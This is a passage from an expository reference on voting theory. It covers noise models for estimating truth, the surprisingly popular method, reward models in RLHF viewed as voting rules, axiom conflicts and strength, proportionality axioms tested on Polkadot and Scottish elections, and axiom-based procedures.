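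They then asked which rules are certain to find the correct ranking as the number of votes grows without limit. All rules that follow pairwise majorities do so under any noise model in which a ranking becomes less likely the more pairs it gets wrong, and so does a second family based on positions on the ballot. There is therefore good reason to expect Copeland's rule, which follows pairwise majorities, to find the truth when there are many votes, although it is not the best estimator for any model with independent voters. But the guarantee requires that voters make mistakes independently and that their votes lean towards the truth, and a crowd with misleading evidence satisfies neither condition. Procaccia, Shah and Zick, in *Voting Rules As Error-Correcting Codes*, dropped the assumption of random noise and designed rules for the worst case, given only how inaccurate the votes are on average.

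### Mean and median

The noise model also matters when voters submit numbers. Suppose five people estimate how many weeks a repair will take, and answer 10, 12, 14, 15 and 49. The mean is 20 and the median is 14.

| Estimate | Sum of absolute errors | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 14 (median) | 4 + 2 + 0 + 1 + 35 = **42** | 16 + 4 + 0 + 1 + 1,225 = 1,246 |
| 20 (mean) | 10 + 8 + 6 + 5 + 29 = 58 | 100 + 64 + 36 + 25 + 841 = **1,066** |

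If errors follow a normal distribution, the probability of an error x is proportional to exp(−x²/2σ²), where σ is the typical size of an error. The most likely truth is then the mean of the votes, because it minimizes the sum of squared errors. Under a Laplace distribution, the probability falls with the absolute error instead of its square, so large errors are less unusual and the most likely truth is the median.

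In the budget example, choosing between these two kinds of distance was a judgement about fairness to minorities, but here it is a factual assumption that we can test against past estimates. If the fifth person wrote 49 but meant 19, correcting the slip lowers the mean to 14 and leaves the median unchanged, so the median is safer when slips are common. But if that person is the only one who has looked inside the machine, the mean and median are both poor estimates. In the model that Pitis and Zhang use, errors are normally distributed and each estimate should be weighted by the number of observations behind it. If the fifth person had five times as many observations as each of the others, the best estimate would be (51 + 5 × 49)/9 ≈ 33 weeks.

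### Surprisingly popular answers

None of these rules helps when most voters share the same misconception. Dražen Prelec, H. Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a remedy in *Nature* in 2017. They asked people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others would answer, then chose the answer that was more popular than predicted.

One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. It is not, but many people think so because it is a large and famous city. Suppose 65 of 100 people say yes and on average predict that 80 percent will agree. The other 35 know that the capital is Harrisburg. They also know that this is a common mistake, so they predict that 70 percent will say yes. The average prediction for "yes" is

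0.65 × 80 + 0.35 × 70 = 76.5 percent.

Only 65 percent say yes. The 35 percent who say no exceed the predicted 23.5 percent, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer. The method works because people who know the right answer often know about the wrong one too, while people who are mistaken seldom realise that there is another answer.

The researchers tested the surprisingly popular method on state capitals, general knowledge, the diagnosis of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting, which is a useful improvement but leaves most of the errors. The method cannot find an answer that nobody knows, and it can overturn a correct majority. If 90 percent of people give the right answer but they predict that 95 percent will, the method picks the wrong answer because it received more votes than predicted.

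It is also easy to manipulate, since anyone who wants an answer to win can vote for it and predict that hardly anyone else will. It also makes little sense for questions of value. If more residents want a park than the town expected, the surprise is not evidence that the park is the better choice.

### When disagreement is not error

In the example about crime, 18 of the 60 voters ranked training above longer prison sentences. Suppose they did so because they think long sentences are cruel, though they accept that these would reduce crime. The Kemeny rule would still treat their votes as 18 mistakes about crime. The same problem arises whenever votes on a question of value are treated as evidence, because the votes of a minority with different values look the same as those of a minority that got the facts wrong.

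The training of AI models offers a current example on a large scale. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers from a language model and choose the better one. Developers fit a *reward model*, which gives every answer x a score r(x), and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The usual noise model, *Bradley-Terry*, assumes that

probability of choosing x over y = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y)))).

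If 60 percent of people choose x over y, x's score should be about 0.41 higher than y's. That gap is reasonable if x is a correct proof and the other 40 percent missed a step. But the gap is the same if 60 percent prefer blunt advice and 40 percent prefer gentle advice. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), when people's preferences differ, pairwise choices alone cannot reveal the mix, and identifying it requires rankings of at least three answers.

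Fitting the scores therefore amounts to holding an election. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with complete data and no limits on the scores, Bradley-Terry ranks answers exactly as the Borda count does. In the earlier example, seven of ten voters rank four options D, E, F, G and three rank them E, F, G, D. A reward model fitted to all their comparisons would give E the highest score, although seven of the ten prefer D. Before fitting, many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice, which they regard as removing noise. Halpern and colleagues show that this produces Copeland's rule instead, which would put D first.

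Real reward models also have to score answers that nobody has compared, so they rely on features of the answers. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies *linear* reward models, which score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. It proves that the usual training method, along with a wide range of variations on it, violates Pareto efficiency, because the trained model can score y above x even when everyone prefers x. These methods also violate *pairwise majority consistency*, which requires the trained model to produce the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair whenever a linear model can produce it.

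The Pareto failure is surprising because the Borda count satisfies that axiom. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain it using an example with only one person. In a numerical version, the features are detail and warmth, and the person cares twice as much about warmth as about detail. The squares of the model's two weights must add up to 1.

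| Answer | Detail | Warmth | The person's score | The fitted model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The person prefers C to B, but the model scores B higher. A differs from the other two answers mainly in detail, and the difference is large, so the model reduces its total error most by putting nearly all its weight on detail. It then gets the small difference between B and C wrong. With several people, no one has to limit the weights in advance, because a large gap in scores adds a lot of error whenever someone disagrees with it, and this limits the weights.

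Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that satisfies both axioms. It fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the answers that a linear model could put there and chooses the one with the most head-to-head wins. It never places an answer above one that everyone prefers to it. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and that they did not set out to outperform existing methods.

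Hollender and Kraiczy later found that Pareto failures can persist even with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks of any fixed width of at least two. Under further assumptions, they restored Pareto efficiency for linear models by using comparisons that cover all directions evenly and are equally far apart, but the model can still contradict consistent majorities. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violates both axioms less often than the standard linear model on real and artificial data.

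Xiao and colleagues (2025) found a result more favourable to current practice. They showed that the standard method respects pairwise majorities if only one person labels each comparison, as *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports. But with one label per pair, the data never include two people disagreeing about the same pair, so the result is reassuring about consistency but provides little evidence of how the model treats minorities.

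It is unclear how often Pareto failures occur in deployed models, and a large group of raters will rarely be unanimous anyway. Hollender and Kraiczy think the axiom matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty. An answer that is worse on every principle should clearly not get a higher score. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) draw a more general lesson from their work on alternative training formulas: the formula acts as a voting rule, and choosing it is a normative decision. Estimation is the right approach for mathematics or programming, where raters' disagreements are mostly errors. Developers should say which voting rule they are using for advice about religion or politics, and why.

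### Checking the voters

An organisation that wants the right answer can check whether its voters are likely to provide it. The simplest way is to include a fair number of questions whose answers it already knows. Someone who guesses on 20 yes-or-no questions has a 25 percent chance of getting at least 12 right, and so of looking like a voter who is right 60 percent of the time. With 100 questions, the chance of getting at least 60 right by guessing is about 3 percent. The test questions also have to resemble the real one, since people who are good at naming state capitals may be bad at forecasting bus ridership.

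For forecasts, the organisation can record the votes and compare them with what happens, as Young's central bank does. This works less well for choices between projects, because only the chosen project has an outcome. A study of grants made by Optimism, a blockchain network, simulates a ground truth instead, but such a test is only as realistic as the simulation.

Questions with known answers also help to test whether voters' errors are independent. If two voters are each wrong 40 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on 16 percent of the questions. In the earlier example with misleading evidence, both are wrong on 19 percent. That difference is easy to miss, but the correlation behind it lowers the chance that a majority of 101 voters is right from 98 percent to 75 percent. The correlation is easier to see in the share of voters who are right on each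 question. With 101 independent voters, that share would nearly always be between 50 and 70 percent. With evidence that sometimes misleads, it would be around 70 percent on most questions and around 30 percent on the rest.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Franz Dietrich that we can never have evidence for both assumptions of Condorcet's jury theorem, voter competence and independence, at once. Measuring competence requires many similar questions, which means ignoring what is special about each. But independence is plausible only after accounting for everything that influenced the voters on this particular question, which leaves only one question from which to measure competence.

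When there is no answer key, asking the same people the same question again some weeks later can help separate mistakes from differences in values, because careless errors will often change between occasions. If the same 40 percent prefer gentle advice both times, they probably mean it, and a rule that treats their answers as noise is the wrong one to use.

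## Checking whether the criteria conflict and whether they exclude anything

A list of criteria for fairness, broad support or accuracy can be useless even if there is a reasonable argument for each one. There may be no voting rule that satisfies all the criteria, or so many rules may satisfy them, including absurd ones, that the list barely narrows the choice. An organisation can check for both problems before a vote, and ballots from past elections help to show how much these problems matter.

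### A conflict between two voters

When two voters choose between a and b, no rule can be anonymous and neutral and always return a single winner. Suppose voter 1 prefers a, voter 2 prefers b, and the rule picks a. If the voters swap ballots, so that voter 1 prefers b and voter 2 prefers a, anonymity requires a to win again. But swapping the names of the options on the original ballots produces the same profile, so neutrality requires b to win. The same argument applies if the rule picks b.

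Committees face this problem whenever a vote is tied, and each of the usual solutions violates one of the requirements. Giving the chair a casting vote violates anonymity. Treating a tied motion as defeated violates neutrality, because it favours the status quo. Declaring a tie violates the requirement of a single winner.

Adding a third voter removes the conflict between anonymity and neutrality when there are two options, but not when there are three. If three voters rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, then renaming A as B, B as C and C as A produces the same three ballots, cast by different voters. Neutrality requires the winner to change with the names, but anonymity doesn't allow this because the set of ballots is the same.

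### The same proof for a computer

Proofs like this soon become too long to find by hand. A *satisfiability solver* is a program that determines whether a set of yes-or-no variables can meet a list of logical conditions. Endriss and Schmidtlein describe how to put axioms into this form, with one variable for each profile and option that is true if the option wins on that profile. Two voters and two options give four profiles and eight variables:

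| Profile | Voter 1 prefers | Voter 2 prefers | "a wins" | "b wins" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | a | a₁ | b₁ |
| 2 | a | b | a₂ | b₂ |
| 3 | b | a | a₃ | b₃ |
| 4 | b | b | a₄ | b₄ |

A single winner requires exactly one of the two variables in each row to be true. Anonymity requires a₂ = a₃ and b₂ = b₃. Neutrality requires a₁ = b₄, b₁ = a₄, a₂ = b₃ and b₂ = a₃. So a₂ = a₃ = b₂, which means that either both options win on profile 2 or neither does. Therefore, none of the 2⁸ = 256 ways to set the variables meets every condition.

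Dropping one requirement at a time shows how many rules satisfy the other two. If ties are allowed, three rules are both anonymous and neutral. Dropping anonymity instead leaves four rules, and dropping neutrality leaves eight.

The method has limits. Five voters and four options already give 24⁵, or about 8 million, profiles and about 32 million variables. Endriss and Schmidtlein also point out that this simple logic can only express an axiom for a fixed number of voters and options. If a solver finds no rule for 12 voters, someone still has to prove that there is none for 13, and if it finds one, there may still be none for a larger electorate.

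### Where two well-known conflicts begin

In 1988, Hervé Moulin proved that no Condorcet-consistent rule satisfies participation. The result requires at least four options, and his proof used 25 voters. Felix Brandt, Christian Geist and Dominik Peters later used a solver to reduce this to 12. For 11 voters and four options, the solver found a rule that satisfies both axioms. A board of nine choosing among four options could therefore have both, but the solver's rule is essentially a huge list of profiles and winners, which would be hard to explain to the board.

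Peters proved in 2018 that, with approval ballots, no rule that returns a single committee can satisfy even weak versions of proportionality and strategyproofness together with a mild efficiency condition. The result holds whenever there are at least three seats, more candidates than seats, and a number of voters divisible by the number of seats. The smallest case has three voters, three seats and four candidates.

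Proportional Approval Voting, with ties broken alphabetically, shows the difficulty at exactly this size. Suppose voter 1 approves a and b, voter 2 approves a and c, and voter 3 approves a and d. Three committees tie for the highest score, and the rule elects a, b and c, which leaves voter 3 with one approved winner. If voter 3 approves only d, the rule elects a, b and d. Voter 3 now gets both candidates they support by hiding their support for a, who wins anyway. Proportional rules create this incentive because they favour voters who appear to have fewer approved winners.

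Scholars disagree about how to react to such proofs. Endriss and Schmidtlein quote Charles Plott's view that people must alter their philosophical positions when their axioms turn out to be incompatible, and contrast it with Philippe Mongin's warning against reading too much into technical results. *Voting by Axioms* (Schmidtlein and Endriss, 2023) cites evidence that the profiles behind the classic impossibility results are very rare in practice. Such a proof is a good reason not to promise voters all the properties at once, but it doesn't show how often a rule will violate one of them.

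### How much an axiom excludes

A list of criteria that no rule satisfies at least draws attention to itself. Criteria that exclude too little are easier to overlook. Endriss and Schmidtlein propose to measure the *strength* of an axiom A by the share of all conceivable voting rules that it excludes:

strength(A) = 1 − (number of rules that satisfy A) / (number of all rules).

With three voters and two options there are 2³ = 8 profiles. A rule can return a, b or a tie on each, so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 rules. Neutrality sorts the profiles into four pairs, each consisting of a profile and its mirror image, and the outcome on one determines the outcome on the other. That leaves 3⁴ = 81 neutral rules, and the strength of neutrality is

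1 − 81/6,561 = 1 − 1/81 ≈ 0.988.

Endriss and Schmidtlein's draft of September 2025 gives 0.9375 for this case. That figure, 1 − 1/16, is correct for rules that never return a tie, but their definition of a rule allows ties, and their formula gives 1 − 1/81. The error does not affect their argument, but it shows why published numbers are worth recomputing before relying on them.

The same count for other axioms, again with three voters and two options, gives:

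| Axiom | Rules that satisfy it | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| No voter is a dictator whose favourite always wins alone | 6,558 | 0.0005 |
| Pareto efficiency | 729 | 0.889 |
| Neutrality | 81 | 0.988 |
| Anonymity | 81 | 0.988 |
| Anonymity and neutrality | 9 | 0.9986 |
| Anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness | 1 | 0.9998 |

The last row is May's theorem, which leaves only majority rule. The axiom in the first row excludes only three rules, one for each possible dictator, but few people would give it up. The number of rules an axiom excludes is therefore a poor guide to its importance.

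Strength can also be a poor guide to how much an axiom narrows the choice among realistic rules. With four options, neutrality leaves the outcome open on only one profile in 24, or about 4 percent. Condorcet consistency leaves it open wherever there is no Condorcet winner, which is at least 11 percent of profiles for any odd number of voters. Neutrality is therefore the stronger axiom by this measure, although nearly every rule in common use is neutral and many are not Condorcet consistent. This happens because almost all of the rules counted are arbitrary lists of outcomes that nobody would propose.

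### Rules that ignore everyone

Anonymity excludes nearly 99 percent of the rules in the table, but the 81 that remain include one that always elects a, one that always elects b and one that always declares a tie. These three satisfy anonymity because they ignore every vote and so treat all voters equally.

In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) treat an AI system as a voting rule f that takes a request X and the stated preferences P₁ to Pₙ of everyone with a stake in the answer. They point out that a system satisfies anonymity if it discards the preferences, so that f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = f(X). They suggest that current systems often ignore such input or have no way to receive it.

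An easy test is to check a few deliberately bad rules against the list of criteria. The rule that always elects A satisfies four of the seven axioms that opened this reference: anonymity, monotonicity, participation and strategyproofness. It fails neutrality, Pareto efficiency and Condorcet consistency. If an organisation had recorded only "equal treatment", "more support never hurts" and "no reason to lie", this rule could satisfy every criterion on its list. One remedy is to add *nonimposition*, which requires that for every option, some set of ballots makes it the only winner. This axiom is weak, but it excludes every rule that ignores the voters.

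### Random committees

An axiom can also exclude many committees in theory but very few on the ballots that people cast. One can check this by drawing committees at random and counting how many satisfy the axiom. In the earlier example, 100 voters in groups of 60, 30 and 10 elect ten of 30 candidates, and each group approves its own ten. About 98.2 percent of all possible committees satisfy JR, because a random draw rarely misses a group completely. Only 0.8 percent satisfy EJR, which requires exactly six, three and one seats for the three groups.

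EJR excludes far fewer committees when the ballots do not form neat blocks. In *Robust and Verifiable Proportionality Axioms for Multiwinner Voting*, Brill and Peters simulated elections with 100 voters, 50 candidates and ten seats under four models of how people vote, and drew one random committee for each election. For many settings, a large share of these committees satisfied EJR, and therefore JR too. In one model, where voters belonged to separate groups and approved about 60 percent of the candidates, more than 60 percent of the random committees satisfied every axiom tested at every level of noise. EJR entitles a group to more than one winner only if all its members agree on several candidates, and large groups of this kind are rare in such data. A rule that always satisfies EJR in these simulations may therefore do so only because EJR excludes few committees.

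Brill and Peters respond with a stricter axiom called *EJR+*. A committee violates EJR+ if, for some number ℓ, there is a losing candidate with at least ℓ × n/k supporters who each approve fewer than ℓ winners. These supporters need to agree only on that one candidate.

The smallest example has two voters and two seats. Voter 1 approves a and b, voter 2 approves a and c, and the committee consists of b and c. This committee satisfies EJR, because the voters agree on only one candidate and each has an approved winner. But the voters have a claim under EJR+, because both approve a, who is not elected, and each has fewer than two approved winners. The claim is a good one, because replacing b with a would give voter 2 a second approved winner, and voter 1 would still have one.

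In the simulations, random committees satisfied EJR+ much less often than EJR in almost every setting. EJR+ is also far easier to check. For each losing candidate and each possible value of ℓ, an auditor counts the candidate's supporters who approve fewer than ℓ winners. But EJR+ does not help voters who have no candidate in common. If the 30 voters in the middle group split their approvals evenly, with three voters approving each of their ten candidates, they still have no claim to a seat under EJR+.

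Brill and Peters apply the same idea to rankings, where the older axiom of proportionality for solid coalitions can be just as undemanding. Suppose four voters elect two of six candidates:

| Voter | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| 2 | E, B, C, D, F, A |
| 3 | D, C, B, F, A, E |
| 4 | F, C, B, E, A, D |

The single transferable vote, the multi-seat version of instant-runoff voting, can elect D and F, the favourites of voters 3 and 4. Voters 1 and 2 make up half the electorate and both rank B second, but neither gets a candidate from their top three. Because they are not a solid coalition, this committee satisfies the older axiom, as does every other committee, but it violates the new one, *rank-PJR+*.

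### What 496 real elections showed

Polkadot, the blockchain network whose designers chose PJR and maximin support as their criteria, has published the ballots from its validator elections. In *Approval-Based Committee Voting in Practice*, Boehmer, Brill and colleagues (2023) collected data from 496 of these elections from July 2021 to May 2023. They recalculated each result under six rules. Each election had between 18,202 and 48,025 voters, weighted by stake, and around a thousand candidates for roughly 300 seats.

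| Rule | Losing candidates with a claim under JR | Losing candidates with a claim under EJR+ | Maximin support, as a share of all stake | Stake an outsider needs to take a third of the seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | 28.3 | 32.3 | 0.0015 | 14% |
| Satisfaction approval voting | 25.1 | 32.3 | 0.0018 | 24% |
| Sequential Proportional Approval Voting | 0 | 0 | 0.0024 | – |
| Method of Equal Shares | 0 | 0 | 0.00269 | – |
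| Sequential Phragmén | 0 | 0 | 0.00270 | 40% |
| Phragmms | 0 | 0 | 0.00272 | 40% |

The figures are averages. Approval voting elects the candidates with the most approvals, and satisfaction approval voting first divides each voter's vote equally among the candidates they approve. Polkadot used sequential Phragmén during this period. Cevallos and Stewart designed the Phragmms rule for Polkadot.

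Approval voting failed JR in all 496 elections, and satisfaction approval voting failed it in all but 36. The other four rules satisfied even the stronger EJR+ in every election, although only the Method of Equal Shares is guaranteed to do so. These results differ sharply from those for the random committees, probably because of the makeup of the electorate. On average, the 31 largest holders had more stake than everyone else combined, and many of them are companies that approve their own candidates. Their ballots resemble those of the three separate blocks more than those of the simulated voters.

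EJR+ separates the two simplest rules from the other four but cannot rank those four, since they all pass. Boehmer and colleagues therefore used other measures. One is whether voters could have paid for the winners from budgets proportional to their stake. Every winner must have the same price, and no losing candidate's supporters may together have more than that price left over. Sequential Proportional Approval Voting met this condition in only 327 elections, while the last three rules in the table always meet it.

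An outsider who wants just one seat needs stake worth 1.1 percent of the total under approval voting, but only 0.27 percent under either Phragmén rule. An organisation that feared a single infiltrator would therefore have a reason to prefer approval voting. But Polkadot mainly feared someone taking a third of the seats, and the Phragmén rules are much safer against that.

### How often monotonicity fails

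A rule can violate an axiom in theory but rarely do so in practice. David McCune and Adam Graham-Squire examined 1,079 Scottish local elections held under the single transferable vote and found monotonicity failures, defined broadly to include participation failures, in 62 of them, or about 6 percent. In an earlier study of 182 American ranked-choice elections, they found such failures were rare.

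The problem is rare, but it does occur in real elections. Bob Kiss won the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, under instant-runoff voting. If several hundred supporters of the Republican candidate, Kurt Wright, had ranked Kiss first instead, Wright would have been eliminated before the Democrat, Andy Montroll, and Montroll would then have beaten Kiss.

These rates depend on which elections one counts. Instant-runoff voting cannot violate monotonicity when the winner has a majority of first-place votes, so a sample with many one-sided contests will make the rule look safer than it is in close contests with three strong candidates. An organisation that expects close contests should calculate the rate for those.

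### From pass or fail to degrees

Bachmann and colleagues propose measuring the rate at which an AI system violates an axiom, because such systems' behaviour is too complex and variable for anyone to prove that the axiom always holds. For participation, the tester would run the system on many requests, with and without each person's stated preferences, and record how often taking part made the result worse for that person. Pareto efficiency is harder to test, because nobody can list every possible answer. They suggest comparing the system's answer with the one it gives when it ignores all preferences. If everyone prefers the answer that ignores preferences, the system has violated Pareto efficiency. They also warn that any violation rate depends heavily on the choice of test cases.

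The violation rate also depends on whether elections or candidates are counted. Approval voting violated JR in 100 percent of the Polkadot elections, but only about 4 percent of the losing candidates had a claim to a seat under JR. Both figures are correct, so opponents of the rule could quote the first and supporters the second. The organisation should therefore choose the unit before it sees the results.

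Another measure, the *proportionality degree*, is the average number of approved winners that a rule guarantees to the members of a group with a claim. Filos-Ratsikas, Gogulapati and Kalantzis (2026), in *Proportionality Degree in Participatory Budgeting*, extended it to votes on public spending. Suppose a group agrees on a set of projects and is large enough for its share of the budget to cover their total cost. They proved that the Method of Equal Shares guarantees its members an average of at least

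½ × (total cost of the projects / cost of the most expensive one − 1)

approved projects. If the group can claim projects worth €600,000 and none costs more than €100,000, the guarantee is 2.5 projects each. If one of them costs €300,000, it falls to 0.5.

Phragmén's rule has the same guarantee, up to a small constant factor, although it fails EJR, which the Method of Equal Shares satisfies. In 100 real budget votes, Phragmén's rule did slightly better on this measure once both rules had spent the money they initially left over. Both did clearly better than the common method of funding the most popular projects first. An organisation that cares about a group's average satisfaction therefore has little reason to prefer the Method of Equal Shares because it satisfies EJR. But an average can hide members who get nothing, so the measure cannot replace EJR if the organisation cares about those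 members.

Most of this work assumes approval ballots. *Robust Proportionality Axioms for Additive Utilities*, from October 2026, extends EJR+ to voters who give each project a number, and it does so by means of prices. Suppose three voters share a budget of 6, so each has 2. Voters 2 and 3 both value an unfunded project at 2, and it costs 2, so together they could buy it for 0.5 per unit of value. They value the projects that did get funding at 1 and 2 respectively. At the same price, those projects plus the new one would cost voter 2

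(1 + 2) × 0.5 = 1.5

and voter 3

(2 + 2) × 0.5 = 2.

Both can afford this, so the unfunded project makes the outcome fail the axiom. For committee elections with approval ballots, this test is equivalent to EJR+. The paper also extends the stronger condition that Becker and colleagues introduced with their proof that the core always exists.

### Trying a formula on one case

All these checks assume that the formula expresses the intended idea, and sometimes it does not. Bachmann and colleagues correctly explain in words that participation means stating one's preferences must never lead to a worse outcome. But their inequality appears to be reversed. As printed, it requires each person to find the outcome *without* their input at least as good as the outcome with it.

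Suppose a single person wants answers in Spanish, and a system answers in Spanish when asked to and in English otherwise. This system does what the participation criterion is meant to encourage, but it violates the printed inequality, which requires the person to find English at least as good as Spanish. A perverse system that switched to English only for people who asked for Spanish would satisfy the inequality.

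Without this check, the mistake could easily carry over into measurements. If stating a preference helped people in 90 percent of tests and hurt them in 10 percent, the printed formula would give a score of 10 percent instead of the correct 90. A system that ignores everyone would score 100 percent under both formulas. It is sensible to test each formula on one case that should clearly pass and one that should clearly fail before a computer applies it to thousands of cases.

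### Weakening, restricting and approximating

When criteria conflict, the most obvious repair is to weaken one of them. William Thomson recommends this as a way to learn how serious an impossibility is, since a conflict that persists under much weaker axioms is a deep one. By that standard the conflict between proportionality and strategyproofness is deep, because Peters's proof already uses weak versions of both. Weakening worked better for Polkadot's designers, who replaced EJR with PJR. In the example where EJR is incompatible with the most secure committee, PJR is compatible with it. But a weakened criterion can keep the same name while excluding very little. An organisation that retreated from EJR to JR could still announce that its rule guaranteed "justified representation", although 98 percent of the possible committees in the example with three blocks satisfy JR.

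A second repair keeps the axioms but requires them to hold only in some situations. With only three options, the rule that elects the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest satisfies both Condorcet consistency and participation, given a fixed way to break ties. Restricting the ballots can also help. If the options lie on a line, such as possible levels of a membership fee, and voters like an option less the further it is from their favourite, then electing the median favourite is Condorcet consistent and strategyproof for an odd number of voters. Voters' opinions are harder to control than the number of options, and someone may prefer both a high fee with good services and no fee at all to a moderate fee. Past ballots can show how common such voters are.

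A designer can also accept some violations and limit how bad they can be. Phragmms guarantees a fixed fraction of the best possible maximin support, which sequential Phragmén does not. In the Polkadot data, the two rules elected different committees in 252 elections. Phragmms had the higher maximin support in 209 of these, but the difference was never more than 0.0002. Such a small difference would be a strong argument that switching rules is not worth the trouble if the aim were to do well under ordinary conditions. But the guarantee is meant for attacks on the network, and an attacker would not vote like the holders in the data.

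### Voting by Axioms

Schmidtlein and Endriss propose a more radical repair, in which the organisation ranks several sets of axioms in advance. They say that a set *forces* an outcome on a profile if every voting rule that satisfies the set returns that outcome. Once the ballots are in, the organisation goes down the list and adopts the outcome forced by the first set that forces one. To guarantee a decision, it can put a set that only one voting rule satisfies at the bottom of the list.

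Suppose the list puts Condorcet consistency first, followed by a set of axioms that only the Borda count satisfies in full. For the 21 voters who ranked four candidates, Condorcet consistency requires C to win. For Condorcet's 60 voters judging how to reduce crime, there is no Condorcet winner, so the Borda axioms decide. Longer sentences win with 69 Borda points, against 58 for more police and 53 for training. The economist Duncan Black proposed this procedure in 1958.

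The method is attractive because it justifies every decision with axioms and allows the list to include axioms that conflict. But ranking sets of axioms is hard for a committee. Schmidtlein and Endriss suggest ranking single axioms and preferring smaller sets, or giving each axiom a weight that reflects how hard it is to persuade people of it and ranking sets with lower totals first. If Pareto efficiency has weight 1, Condorcet consistency 3 and anonymity 5, then the first two together total 4 and come before anonymity alone. A solver can work out what each set forces, but the problem is computationally hard in the same technical sense as checking EJR. Schmidtlein and Endriss recommend the method for important decisions by small groups with few options. In a later summary, *Voting by Axioms (Extended Abstract)* (2024), they add that the method's decisions are appropriate only if the axioms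 are.

Less obviously, the whole procedure may violate the axioms on its own list. One of the usual axioms behind the Borda count is consistency, the axiom about combining the votes of two districts. Black's procedure violates it, even though the Borda count, which the procedure falls back on, satisfies it. In the earlier example that set consistency against Condorcet consistency, Black's procedure declares a three-way tie in the first district and elects A in the second, so consistency requires A to win the combined vote. But the procedure elects C, the Condorcet winner among all nine voters.

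The procedure can violate even the axiom ranked first. Suppose an organisation ranks Pareto efficiency first and "always elect A" second. One voter ranks the options B, C, A and another ranks them C, B, A. Pareto efficiency excludes A, because both voters prefer B to A, but it does not choose between B and C. Since it does not force a single outcome, the procedure applies the second axiom and elects A.

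Schmidtlein and Endriss prove a theorem about axioms that constrain one profile at a time, such as Pareto efficiency. On all the profiles where such an axiom belongs to the set that decides, the outcomes agree with some voting rule that satisfies the axiom. Their paper also makes a looser remark, to which *Axiomatic Choice* gives a counterexample where the procedure satisfies neither of two such axioms overall. This does not refute the theorem, which does not cover profiles where another set decides. But the procedure goes wrong on those profiles in the example with B and C, so the theorem is less reassuring than it sounds.

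### The Decision-Evaluation Paradox

In *Axiomatic Choice*, Abramowitz and Mattei identify a further problem that arises when an axiom concerns the rule as well as the result. An organisation can follow such an axiom in every decision and still violate it, which they call the *Decision-Evaluation Paradox*. Their minimal example has two profiles and two outcomes. To make this concrete, suppose a club's constitution requires it to use the rule "always keep the present policy" when turnout is low and "always change the policy" when turnout is high.

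| | Low turnout | High turnout |
|---|---|---|
| Rule the constitution requires | Always keep | Always change |
| Outcome if the club follows it | Keep | Change |
| Rule the club is really using | Keep if turnout is low, change if it is high | Keep if turnout is low, change if it is high |

A voting rule covers every possible profile, so a procedure that keeps the policy in one case and changes it in the other differs from both rules the constitution names. Every decision therefore violates the constitution's wording, even though the outcome is always the intended one. An axiom that determines every outcome cannot produce this paradox if it concerns only the rule, or only the ballots and the result.

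This affects what an organisation can honestly tell its members. Suppose a club follows Black's procedure, there is no Condorcet winner, and a member who insists on the Borda count asks how the club chose the winner. The answer "We used the Borda count" is misleading if the member wants the Borda count to apply whatever the ballots are, because with slightly different ballots the club would have ignored the Borda scores. The answer is harmless if the member only wants the Borda winner to win this time.

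An organisation should publish the combined procedure as a single voting rule. It can then check that rule against every criterion on the list, and would find that the rule allows a winner like A.

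## Testing the criteria on the judgement of those affected

Logic can show that a voting rule allows a winner like A, whom 13 of the club's 21 members ranked last, but not whether the members would mind. If a criterion is supposed to express what they meant by "an equal say" or "broad support", someone has to ask them whether it does. The easiest way is to show them small examples in which the proposed criteria lead to different winners.

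### A test question and what to do with the answers

Suppose a committee has three candidate translations of "broad support". The winner could be the option that beats every other head-to-head, the one with the most Borda points, or the one that the fewest people rank last. The committee could ask each member:

> Five colleagues have to choose one of three activities, X, Y or Z, for an afternoon together. You are not one of the five. Two of the colleagues rank the activities X, Y, Z, from best to worst. The other three rank them Z, X, Y. All five rankings are honest. Which activity would be best for the group? Which other activity, if any, would be just as good?

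Z beats both other activities by 3 to 2, but X has 7 Borda points to Z's 6, and nobody ranks X last. A member who answers Z is therefore siding with the majority, while the answer X fits both the Borda count and the criterion of avoiding last places. A second question can separate those two criteria. If two colleagues rank the activities X, Y, Z and three rank them Z, Y, X, then Z wins both the head-to-head votes and the Borda count, but Y is the only activity that nobody ranks last.

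Suppose the committee favoured the Borda count, but most members answer Y to the second question. The committee could respond by changing the criterion. If a first place is worth 1 point, a second place s points and a last place nothing, Y gets 5s points and Z gets 3, so Y wins whenever s is above 0.6. The Borda count sets s at 0.5, too low to match most members' answers.

The other response is to test the judgement on a harder case. If 99 of 100 people rank the activities Z, Y, X and one ranks them X, Y, Z, the option with the fewest last places is Y. Someone who chose Y because "nobody should get their last choice" may find this result absurd and withdraw the principle, but may still want Y when the split is 3 to 2. With five people and a split of 4 to 1, Y wins only if s is above 0.8, so a person who chooses Y at 3 to 2 and Z at 4 to 1 is consistent, with an s between 0.6 and 0.8. The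 philosopher John Rawls called the goal of moving back and forth between principles and cases in this way *reflective equilibrium*.

### How people combine other people's rankings

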